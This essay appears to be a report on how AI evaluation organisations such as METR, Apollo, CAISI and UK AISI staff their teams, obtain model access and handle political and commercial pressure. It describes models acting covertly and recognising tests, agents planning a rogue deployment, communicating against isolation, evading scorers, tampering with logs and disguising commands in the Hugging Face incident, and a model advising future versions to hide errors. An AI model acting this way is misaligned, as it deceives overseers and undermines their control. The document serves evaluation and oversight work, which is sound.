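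Apollo has also added work that a pure evaluator wouldn't need to do. The team behind its monitoring tools has a research group and a product group. The product, Watcher, can block an agent's action in real time or help a company analyse what its agents have already done. The governance team works on loss of control, developers' internal use of their models and automated AI research. It writes policy advice and does threat modelling, which a research scientist might do elsewhere.

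Selling a product changes which staff an evaluator needs. If a company relies on Apollo's Watcher to stop an agent from leaking a password, the tool has to work at all hours, so Apollo needs engineers on call. It also needs people to find customers, help them install the tool and meet their security requirements. These employees can make the organisation look larger without enabling it to run more evaluations. However, the product may improve the research. Apollo expects customers' experience to improve its monitors, and it intends to publish what it learns so that AI developers can improve theirs. Monitoring agents in real companies may also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

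Selling Watcher could affect Apollo's independence in two opposite ways. If a developer whose models Apollo evaluates also buys Watcher, Apollo could lose a customer by publishing a critical report. But Watcher is easier to sell when people worry about misbehaving agents, so Apollo could also gain from an alarming report. The second pressure gets less attention, but both matter when reading Apollo's reports.

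Apollo's May update doesn't discuss either conflict. The closest safeguard is the independent mission director on Apollo's board, who may be able to stop the company from putting sales ahead of its purpose but won't be present when a researcher decides whether an ambiguous transcript counts as deception. Apollo could address this by keeping sales staff away from evaluations, publishing its scoring rules and naming any evaluated developer that is also a customer. Someone commissioning an evaluation could ask for all three in the contract.

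### In-house teams

An in-house team usually takes its questions from the company's safety policy. METR compared twelve published policies and found that they shared several elements, including capability thresholds, security for the model's files and protections for deployment. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company promises to act, such as by strengthening its security or holding back a release.

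Suppose a company promises extra protection once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. Someone has to turn "serious" and "little" into tasks that a model can pass or fail. Evaluators run the tasks, security staff protect the model's files, and other engineers build and test the protections. The company's leaders then decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the model. A company with separate thresholds for cyber and biological risks tends to need a group for each, because the same people can rarely judge both.

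Thresholds also put pressure on in-house evaluators, because finding that a model is better at hacking than expected may delay a product that hundreds of their colleagues have worked on. The company should therefore say who may overrule the evaluators, and write down what counts as crossing the threshold before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an inconvenient result will lead to arguments about what the threshold meant.

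Developers describe some of this work, and how much outsiders contributed to it, in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and neither lists any from CAISSI. CAISSI may still have found some, since developers choose what to include and CAISSI may have reported in confidence. It helps to note separately who ran each test, who interpreted the result and who approved the release, because an outside tester who is fully credited in a card may have had no say in the decision to release.

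In 2026 companies did not always make the final decision about access to their models. The Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the public release of GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. An in-house team may now have to explain its results to officials within days, so it needs a policy liaison or scientist who understands the tests and can discuss them with officials.

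Company boards may become another audience. The September accord with President Trump also commits developers to reviews by their boards of directors, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. These reviews are only useful if the board hears about doubtful results before the release, so the head of evaluation should be able to report to the board directly rather than through the executives responsible for the launch.

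Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that the mission of the government's own evaluators is unclear if developers set up internal systems and hire outside evaluators. One argument for a government team is that it can use classified knowledge and has no product to sell, but this is less convincing if the government won't let the team report what it finds.

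### When politics or money decides

Politicians have sometimes influenced CAISI's work by changing its mandate. When Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he also gave it a role in judging "adversary" systems and international competition. CAISI's later work on Chinese models followed from these new instructions. According to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired had reported earlier that year that managers told the institute's staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated.

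The events of 2026 are harder to explain this way. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before they release them to other partners. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among them, according to the version Hindustan Times published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

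Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security a bigger role in model evaluation. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. Others were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans while promoting innovation.

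CAISI kept testing models internally and did not stop publishing entirely. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart assessed another Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI also released incident guidance in October and, in November, a draft on uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people with a task. The Associated Press' statement in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But both assessments were of Chinese models, which suggests that the government may be more willing to publish findings about foreign competitors than about American companies.

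The halt left the six teams in place. At the end of September, the Frontier Assessment team was still responsible for writing reports and memos for officials, and Applied Systems was still responsible for contributing to peer-reviewed papers. But the halt changed who could read the assessments. An internal assessment can be as careful as a published one, but outside researchers can't find its mistakes. The halt also made it harder for CAISSI to follow the guidelines it had drafted on making evaluations transparent and reproducible.

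Secrecy also makes it hard to plan staffing for the new testing programme. The White House met its deadline for the voluntary framework, but by early August it had not disclosed the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, MeriTalk reports. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret two months later. CAISSI would need far more engineers to test every new American model within 30 days than to advise other agencies. Outsiders can't judge whether it has enough staff without knowing its role.

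An institute's budget also limits how many people it can hire. Transformer reports that CAISSI had about $15m to spend this year, because it could add half of a two-year, $10m federal loan to its regular $10m. At $250,000 a person, the extra $5m would raise the theoretical limit from 40 employees to 60. But a loan is better suited to computing or short contracts than to permanent posts, since salaries continue after the loan runs out. CAISSI could therefore be unable to staff six strong teams even if its mandate called for them.

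Apollo is an example outside government. It employs people to develop a commercial product, although it could study scheming without selling anything. Investors expect income from a company, and that expectation explains the product group better than the mandate does.

### Closer ties to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous. ABC News carried the same story, so its report isn't separate confirmation. According to CNA, under October's plan to move three senior officials there, they would report to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The AP and CNA accounts may describe the same change at different stages.

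The best argument for closer ties is that CAISSI has had little effect where it is. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, it seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and its then head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Good evaluations are of little use if the people making the decision don't ask for them. Explaining the move, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to the decisions.

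Closer ties might also bring the centre more prominence and money, since Kratsios already agrees that it would benefit from more resources. The British example also supports closer ties, since UK AISI has the backing of the Prime Minister's office and, according to Transformer, appears to have more influence across government than CAISI, despite having no power to regulate.

Critics fear that officials could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter. He says this favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The president has put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders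 include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but also the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

The June halt supports the concern about muted findings, since officials reportedly stopped assessments from being published, but the critics give no example of an official altering a result. The White House also might not always favour industry. Cairncross wants security to count for more in model evaluation, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. CAISSI's leaders might therefore face conflicting pressure.

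Britain's evaluator is close to the head of government, yet its findings still appear in developers' system cards. The American arrangement is risky mainly because it lacks a clear rule about publication, and less because of the distance between offices. If the same officials manage the centre's leaders, decide what it may publish and argue over whether a model should go on sale, they can keep an awkward result out of the debate by withholding it.

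The move would also split the organisation, with senior managers at the White House and most of the researchers still at NIST. Someone at NIST would still need the authority to settle technical disputes and reject a test that isn't ready. Otherwise, the researchers would have to refer those decisions to people busy with the politics of a release. The staff would have some protection under either reporting line if the mandate named this person and specified who may delay a report and for how long.

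Congress could write such rules into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee advanced in June, would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered other departments, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Department of Energy, for instance, has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But if it moved, CAISSI would lose easy access to NIST's standards staff, who already share some of its work.

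A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISSI license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISSI would then need staff to examine applications, investigate complaints and defend its decisions in court, duties that none of its six current teams has.

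## How access to models changes the skills a team needs

Outside evaluators can test only publicly available models and whatever else a developer lets them use. Even excellent researchers can't find out through a public website whether the AI agents a company uses internally misbehave. A founder should find out what access the team will realistically get before hiring anyone.

The table lists the levels of access, roughly from shallowest to deepest. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves.

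| What the evaluator may use | A question it can now answer | Skills that become important |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | Attacking safeguards |
| An unreleased model, through an interface | Does the new model call for action before release? | Elicitation and fast engineering |
| A version with safeguards off | What could the model do if its protections failed? | Knowledge of the threat, secure test systems |
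| The model's written reasoning | Why did it act as it did, and did it notice the test? | Reading transcripts, data analysis |
| The weights, or further training | Could training bring out a hidden ability? | Training models, studying their internals |
| Internal records and staff interviews | What has happened inside the company, and did anyone notice? | Investigation, data analysis, keeping secrets |
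| A lasting place inside the company | Do the company's safety claims stay true as its models change? | Most of the above, for months at a time |

An evaluator may get these levels out of order. An investigator can read a company's internal records, for instance, without ever touching the weights.

### Testing through an interface

Anyone with an account can test a public product. The results show what ordinary users can get from it, but they don't separate the model's ability from the effect of its protections. If the product doesn't help with a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. Because the product is already public, the test also comes too late to affect the release.

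An interface to an unreleased model solves the timing problem if the developer opens it early enough. Some outside evaluators have had less than a week before release, and others more than twenty working days. A team with a week can run only the tests it has already built, while a month gives it time to look into odd results, repair a faulty task and run everything again. A team that usually gets a week should probably hire an engineer to keep its existing tests working before it hires another scientist to design new ones. It also needs money for computing. Testing several AI agents on a single cyber benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, excluding engineers' time, according to *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues.

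Elicitation matters most at this level, because the evaluator has little evidence except the model's answers. METR (2024) gave three reasons for trying to enhance a model instead of testing it as it arrives. Someone who steals the model could train it further. Nobody can predict what thousands of users will achieve with clever prompts. And a developer could have adjusted the model so that it fails the evaluator's tasks.

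The evaluator can guard against such adjustments by using tasks the developer has never seen. But an interface normally runs on the developer's computers, so the developer may be able to record the tasks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators therefore have secrets to protect, just as developers do. Someone on the team has to understand what the developer can log, and the agreement should specify what the developer may keep.

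UK AISI had deeper access in 2026, when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers switched off. These filters detect and block dangerous requests. Testing without them shows what an attacker might gain by bypassing them or stealing the model, which helps the company decide how closely to guard the model. For this kind of test, the team needs people who know how real intrusions work and an environment that can contain a model attempting one.

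### Reading the reasoning and changing the model

A score shows that a model failed a task, but the model's written reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the task, gave up or decided not to try. Developers often hide the full reasoning from ordinary users, so evaluators usually have to ask for it.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which reports a joint study with Apollo, illustrates what access to a model's reasoning adds. OpenAI trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to read and think about rules against scheming before they acted. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results, and that the findings depended on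 being able to read and trust the reasoning. An evaluator with only the scores would have seen a roughly thirtyfold improvement and had much less chance of noticing that the models might have recognised the tests.

The study also needed specially trained versions of the models. Apollo could have designed the experiment alone, but it couldn't have run it on o3 without OpenAI's help, because OpenAI hadn't released the weights. A team doing this kind of work needs people who have trained models, and it may need interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) had already argued that tests of inputs and outputs alone can't explain a model's behaviour.

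This is a good argument for access to a model's internals, but not necessarily for giving a small evaluator its own copy of the weights, which would make the evaluator a much more attractive target for thieves. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines remote evaluation with technical protections for both sides' data. If the experiments run on the developer's computers, the evaluator can employ fewer security staff, but it needs an engineer who can check that the developer ran the right model with the right settings.

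### Records, interviews and METR's two investigations

For its Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026), METR tested internal models at four companies, read the models' reasoning, and reviewed private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

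Testing the models could help METR assess the agents' ability and motive. Their opportunity also depends on what each company lets its agents do and how closely it watches them, so METR staff had to question four companies about this and make the answers comparable. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report, according to the METR posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

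One person can sometimes do useful work with this kind of access. In a separate exercise, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A document review needs different skills. In May, METR (2026) used private material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and told readers to rely on the original, which covered Anthropic's report as METR first received it. Other reviewers could also publish both versions so that readers can see what changed.

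METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows most clearly what a team needs once it is inside an AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who worked under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to that of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments. They returned on 15–16 August for a fuller set of transcripts, because METR had told OpenAI the earlier set was incomplete. METR published the report on 26 August.

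The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that about 1,200 agents had used, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. At half an hour per transcript, one person would need 650 hours, or about sixteen working weeks, to read them all. METR says the transcripts are extremely long, so half an hour is probably too little. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

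The team used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That amount is equal to nearly 5% of METR's 2024 spending. OpenAI also allowed METR to send requests at an unusually high rate. A team that refuses free credits would need to raise this money in advance or read only a sample.

The report shows why data analysts were needed. METR used an AI classifier to sort the messages by purpose, but it was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with its logs, so METR combined the two categories in its chart. Agents had also tampered with their own records. They had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale, so an analyst who treated every transcript as accurate would have made mistakes.

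OpenAI's staff could clear up other points. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term in many of the messages, meant a stage of a project, but they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put great effort into evading this check, but METR understands that OpenAI never implemented it. An investigator who had seen only the agents' reasoning could easily have reported the check as real.

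OpenAI chose which dates were in scope and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR had included more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim passages in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without explanation.

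METR also admits that its investigators faced a pressure that its ban on fees can't remove, because they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator in this position could ask a colleague who has no dealings with the developer to review those decisions. The team should get permission at the start for that colleague to see the confidential material.

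OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other on every point.

METR has since called for deeper access in future investigations. It wants investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. For the most thorough work, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. An evaluator would need staff who understand model training to plan such an experiment, and would probably need the developer's computers to run it.

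All this work requires people whom a developer will trust with secrets. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical, and bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. Such rules protect the developer but make it harder to get a second opinion from a colleague, so at least two people on each project should be able to see the same evidence.

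### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic says its evaluators will also have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

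Apollo welcomed the promises because it thinks tests of finished models come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the risk depends on both the model and the company's procedures. Training can also produce warning signs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

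Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluator tries to prove or disprove them and reports publicly. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims for a developer to support, all concerning "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it under control. An evaluator would need somewhat different people to check each one:

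| The developer's claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Researchers who understand reinforcement learning and can search training records |
| Strong tests don't bring it out | Specialists in elicitation and red-teaming |
| Models never tried it inside the company | Investigators and data analysts who can search logs |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Researchers who can test monitors and read models' reasoning |

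According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. That objection seems right, even though Accenture can probably supply staff faster than a small nonprofit. Apollo's sales of Watcher to a developer it evaluates would be a concern for the same reason.

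On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". Apollo's six-person, four-month pilot will examine the four claims. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Another METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results in release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

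Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will send interpretability researchers to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still make models safer, but it isn't an independent check in the same sense as METR's.

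Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is in some ways more generous than earlier arrangements. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 500 person-days on the project, while METR's three investigators spent at most 18 at OpenAI in the summer. Apollo's team can see relevant code, training data and the rewards a model received, and can question versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable.

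The limits on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

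These rules affect whom Apollo should send. A good interviewer will get leads, but the team also needs someone who can find the record or run the experiment that proves them, because without that proof it could publish very little of what it learned.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He is right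 on the evidence so far, because the assessors need permission for conversations that most employees can have freely. Apollo itself calls the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Before interviewing anyone, an evaluator should get written rules about what employees may say. It also needs interviewers who can explain those rules and won't promise more confidentiality than the agreement allows.

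### What in-house teams can do that outsiders can't

An in-house team doesn't need to negotiate for most of this. It can test a model repeatedly during training, question the engineer who wrote the code, and discuss the results without redactions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a system in which internal teams assess models' capabilities and the protections against them, and outsiders "complement and support" this work. This is the developers' own view of how the work should be divided, but it is realistic for daily testing, because no evaluator the size of METR could follow every training run at four companies.

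Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can learn. It argues that studying scheming also requires skills that aren't needed to build models, and that an outside group can gather those skills and use them at several developers. This works only if several developers give the group access to their models.

In-house evaluators are under pressure not to delay a release, and they may share assumptions with the people who trained the model. Hiring more scientists won't change this, but a developer could ask an outside team to choose and repeat a sample of its tests.

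Outside access also takes up the developer's staff time. OpenAI employees answered METR's questions and collected data while their investigation was still going on. A company that promises embedded evaluators should give some of its engineers time to prepare records for them. Otherwise, evaluators who have been granted access may still spend weeks waiting for a usable dataset.

### When a developer withdraws access

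Outside evaluators, including government institutes, depend on voluntary agreements for any access beyond the public product and models that anyone can download. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026 and later resumed them. That same month, it disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The halt may well have been sensible while Anthropic checked that such tests were safe, but it meant that the company under evaluation decided when outside cyber testing stopped and when it could resume.

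An evaluator can't prevent this, but it can ask for better terms in advance. An agreement could require notice and a reason for any halt, allow the evaluator to announce the halt, and let the team finish analysing data it already has. The agreement could also treat dangerous and harmless tests separately, so that a problem with cyber tests doesn't stop a study of whether a model flatters its users.

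While access is halted, the team can still test the public product, as long as it reports the result as a test of the model and its safeguards together. It can also study open-weight models on its own computers without a developer's permission. This can reveal faults in the tests, though it won't show what the withheld model can do. Domain experts can write new tasks and collect human baselines, while engineers repair the test systems and scientists check automatic graders against human judgement. This work will help the team make good use of a short testing window when access returns.

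The team should also tell its readers what it couldn't check. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal based on a survey of 28 earlier works, recommends that evaluation reports state who the evaluators were, what resources and access they had, and how they protected the integrity of the process. If testing was halted, the report should also give the dates it stopped and resumed, and the model versions the team never saw. Without these details, an official may mistake a gap in testing for a period in which evaluators found nothing wrong.

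A long halt is also a financial problem. If a team gets most of its work from one developer, its cyber specialists may have little to do for weeks, and an evaluator that charges for its work may have no income to cover their salaries. Working with several developers reduces this risk, as does keeping a reserve large enough to pay staff for a few months. Founders can also hire people who can switch to testing open-weight models or researching test methods, even if they are slightly less specialised than the best candidates for testing a single developer's systems.

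## Dividing the technical work between researchers, engineers and security staff

Once a team knows what access it will have, it must decide who designs the tests, who keeps them running and who stops the model from reaching anything outside the test environment. Job adverts are the best public evidence of how employers divide this work, but they show what an employer wants from its next recruit, and current staff may work differently.

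### How the employers divide the work

| Employer | Chooses questions and answers for conclusions | Runs the evaluations | Builds and maintains the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, misuse red team | Research scientists | Research engineers, with some overlap | Research engineers |
| METR | Researchers, hired through one advert | Evaluation execution staff | Platform and cloud engineers |
| Apollo | Research scientists and engineers | Evaluations engineers | Software engineers |
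| CAISSI, Frontier Assessment | Member of technical staff | The same person | The same person |

The UK AI Security Institute separates the roles most clearly. In its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Engineers build what the experiments need and are responsible for making them reliable, fast and reproducible. But staff may combine the two kinds of work or alternate between them, and the advert lists the same desirable experience for both, including publications at leading conferences and clean research code.

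METR has made its research jobs broader and its engineering jobs narrower. In March 2026, it merged its adverts for several kinds of researcher, including research stream leaders, into one (METR, 2026). It was hiring mainly for the stream that runs evaluations. METR advertised separately for a cloud engineer with at least eight years' experience to manage systems that run many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) at once.

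By August, METR was advertising a separate job for running evaluations, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The job requires strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail, while a feel for research is a bonus. Although the role is specialised, the recruit will also write up results, manage several evaluations at once and deal with developers and regulators.

Apollo gives evaluation campaigns to a separate group of engineers. According to Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025), they run a campaign about every two weeks, with thousands of runs across hundreds of test environments. They search the transcripts with help from AI, follow up anything strange with new experiments, send the evidence to the developer and answer its questions. Other software engineers build Apollo's internal tools, which Apollo says have greatly sped up its evaluations.

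At that rate Apollo would run about 26 campaigns a year, and without campaign engineers its researchers would rarely get an uninterrupted month. The advert appeared in November 2025, and the rate may have changed because Apollo has since made evaluations its second research priority. One weakness of the arrangement is that a campaign engineer needs either good research judgement or a scientist nearby, because deciding which of several thousand transcripts matter is scientific work. Apollo's evaluation team had eleven people at the time, with members leading individual projects under one team leader, so its campaign engineers and scientists probably worked closely together.

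CAISSI expects the widest range of work from one person. Under its previous name, CAISI, it advertised for a member of its Frontier Assessment team to develop and run evaluations, analyse trends in AI, maintain the experiment software and explain the findings to officials. Someone who has done all of this can tell an official exactly how a score was produced. But software maintenance is likely to suffer, because it can usually wait another week and briefings have deadlines.

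CAISI also hired scientists and engineers through a single advert for its Agent Security team. Applicants could qualify through experience in building AI software, machine-learning research or cybersecurity. This widens the pool, but a manager who takes the best applicant each time could end up with three researchers and no one with security experience. Managers can reduce this risk by deciding before each hiring round which of the three kinds of experience the team lacks.

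The AI companies' job adverts from 2026 also combine research and engineering, Anthropic's in the job title and Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's in the duties. These teams can probably rely on colleagues elsewhere in the company for computing and security, so a small independent evaluator that copied their job descriptions might leave out work that those colleagues do.

### Generalists or specialists

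METR's older adverts show that software engineering was the first job to become separate. When its technical team had about 12 people, METR advertised a single research post that covered designing tasks, analysing human performance, running evaluations and testing elicitation methods. But its vacancy list from about the same time, April 2025, included a software engineer to work only on evaluation tools. By July, when the whole organisation had about 30 people, METR's *Senior Software Engineer* advert was for a developer of its evaluation platform. Research could stay general for longer because one researcher can design an experiment alone, while everyone depends on the same platform.

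A team with ten technical staff should hire mostly generalists. Testing campaigns arrive unevenly, and a generalist can write tasks in a quiet month and run them in a busy one. Someone running a task they wrote will also recognise a suspicious answer to it, and no knowledge is lost in a handover. Specialists are risky in a team this small. A full-time security engineer would take up a tenth of the technical posts, and testing could stop if the only infrastructure engineer fell ill during a campaign.

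A team of ten should still include at least one infrastructure engineer and at least one person with professional security experience. Researchers tend to put off maintenance because a new result earns more credit than a reliable server, and few of them can tell whether a test environment is truly closed. One person may fill both roles for a short time. The METR cloud engineer's duties include IT support, user accounts and work with outside security consultants, which shows how a small employer can combine several jobs in one position. A second person should know the systems well enough to restart them.

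Specialists become more useful as a team grows, because their work helps more people. If a platform engineer saves each researcher three hours a week, a team of five researchers gains 15 hours, less than half the engineer's own working week. A team of fifty gains 150 hours, nearly four people's full-time work. An organisation of a hundred can also keep two or three people in each specialism, so that one resignation doesn't leave it with no one.

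But when specialists divide the work, a scientist who needs a small change to the platform may wait a week behind other teams' requests, and the engineer who makes it may not know what the experiment is for. In late 2024, METR dealt with this by having engineers attend the researchers' regular meetings and encouraging them to suggest research ideas. AISI's practice of letting people alternate should help too. A team of a hundred also needs a few people who understand a whole campaign, since specialists can each do their part correctly and still produce a test that measures the wrong thing.

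### Human comparison data

Some evaluations need work from people outside the staff. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, METR pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. Evaluators call these attempts baselines.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 human baselines totalling 2,529 hours. These covered 148 of its 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 (16%), compared with 6 of the 14 tasks of that length (43%) in the previous set.

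This happened just as the long tasks became important. On the new set, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end is just over twelve hours, so the score depends partly on tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimated. METR (2026) acknowledged the gap in the announcement and was working on more long tasks.

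METR doesn't attribute the missing measurements to a lack of staff, but a rough calculation suggests that staffing was a bigger obstacle than money. In the 2025 study, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR uses times only from successful attempts. Suppose it wanted three successful times for each of the 26 unmeasured tasks. If half of all attempts failed and each took eight hours, METR would need 156 attempts and about 1,250 hours. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advert from early 2025, offered $100 an hour before bonuses, so the total would be about $125,000. Longer tasks and bonuses could multiply that several times, but METR spent $8.2m in 2024 and could probably have afforded it.

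Finding the people is harder because each attempt needs someone with the right skills and at least a full day to spare, and anyone who repeats a task already knows something about the answer. A listing on the jobs site aitrainer.work, which recruited people for machine-learning baselines through the intermediary Mercor, limited each contractor to one attempt per task. Somebody must then check that the contractor followed the rules and decide whether a failure means the task is hard, the instructions are unclear or the contractor gave up.

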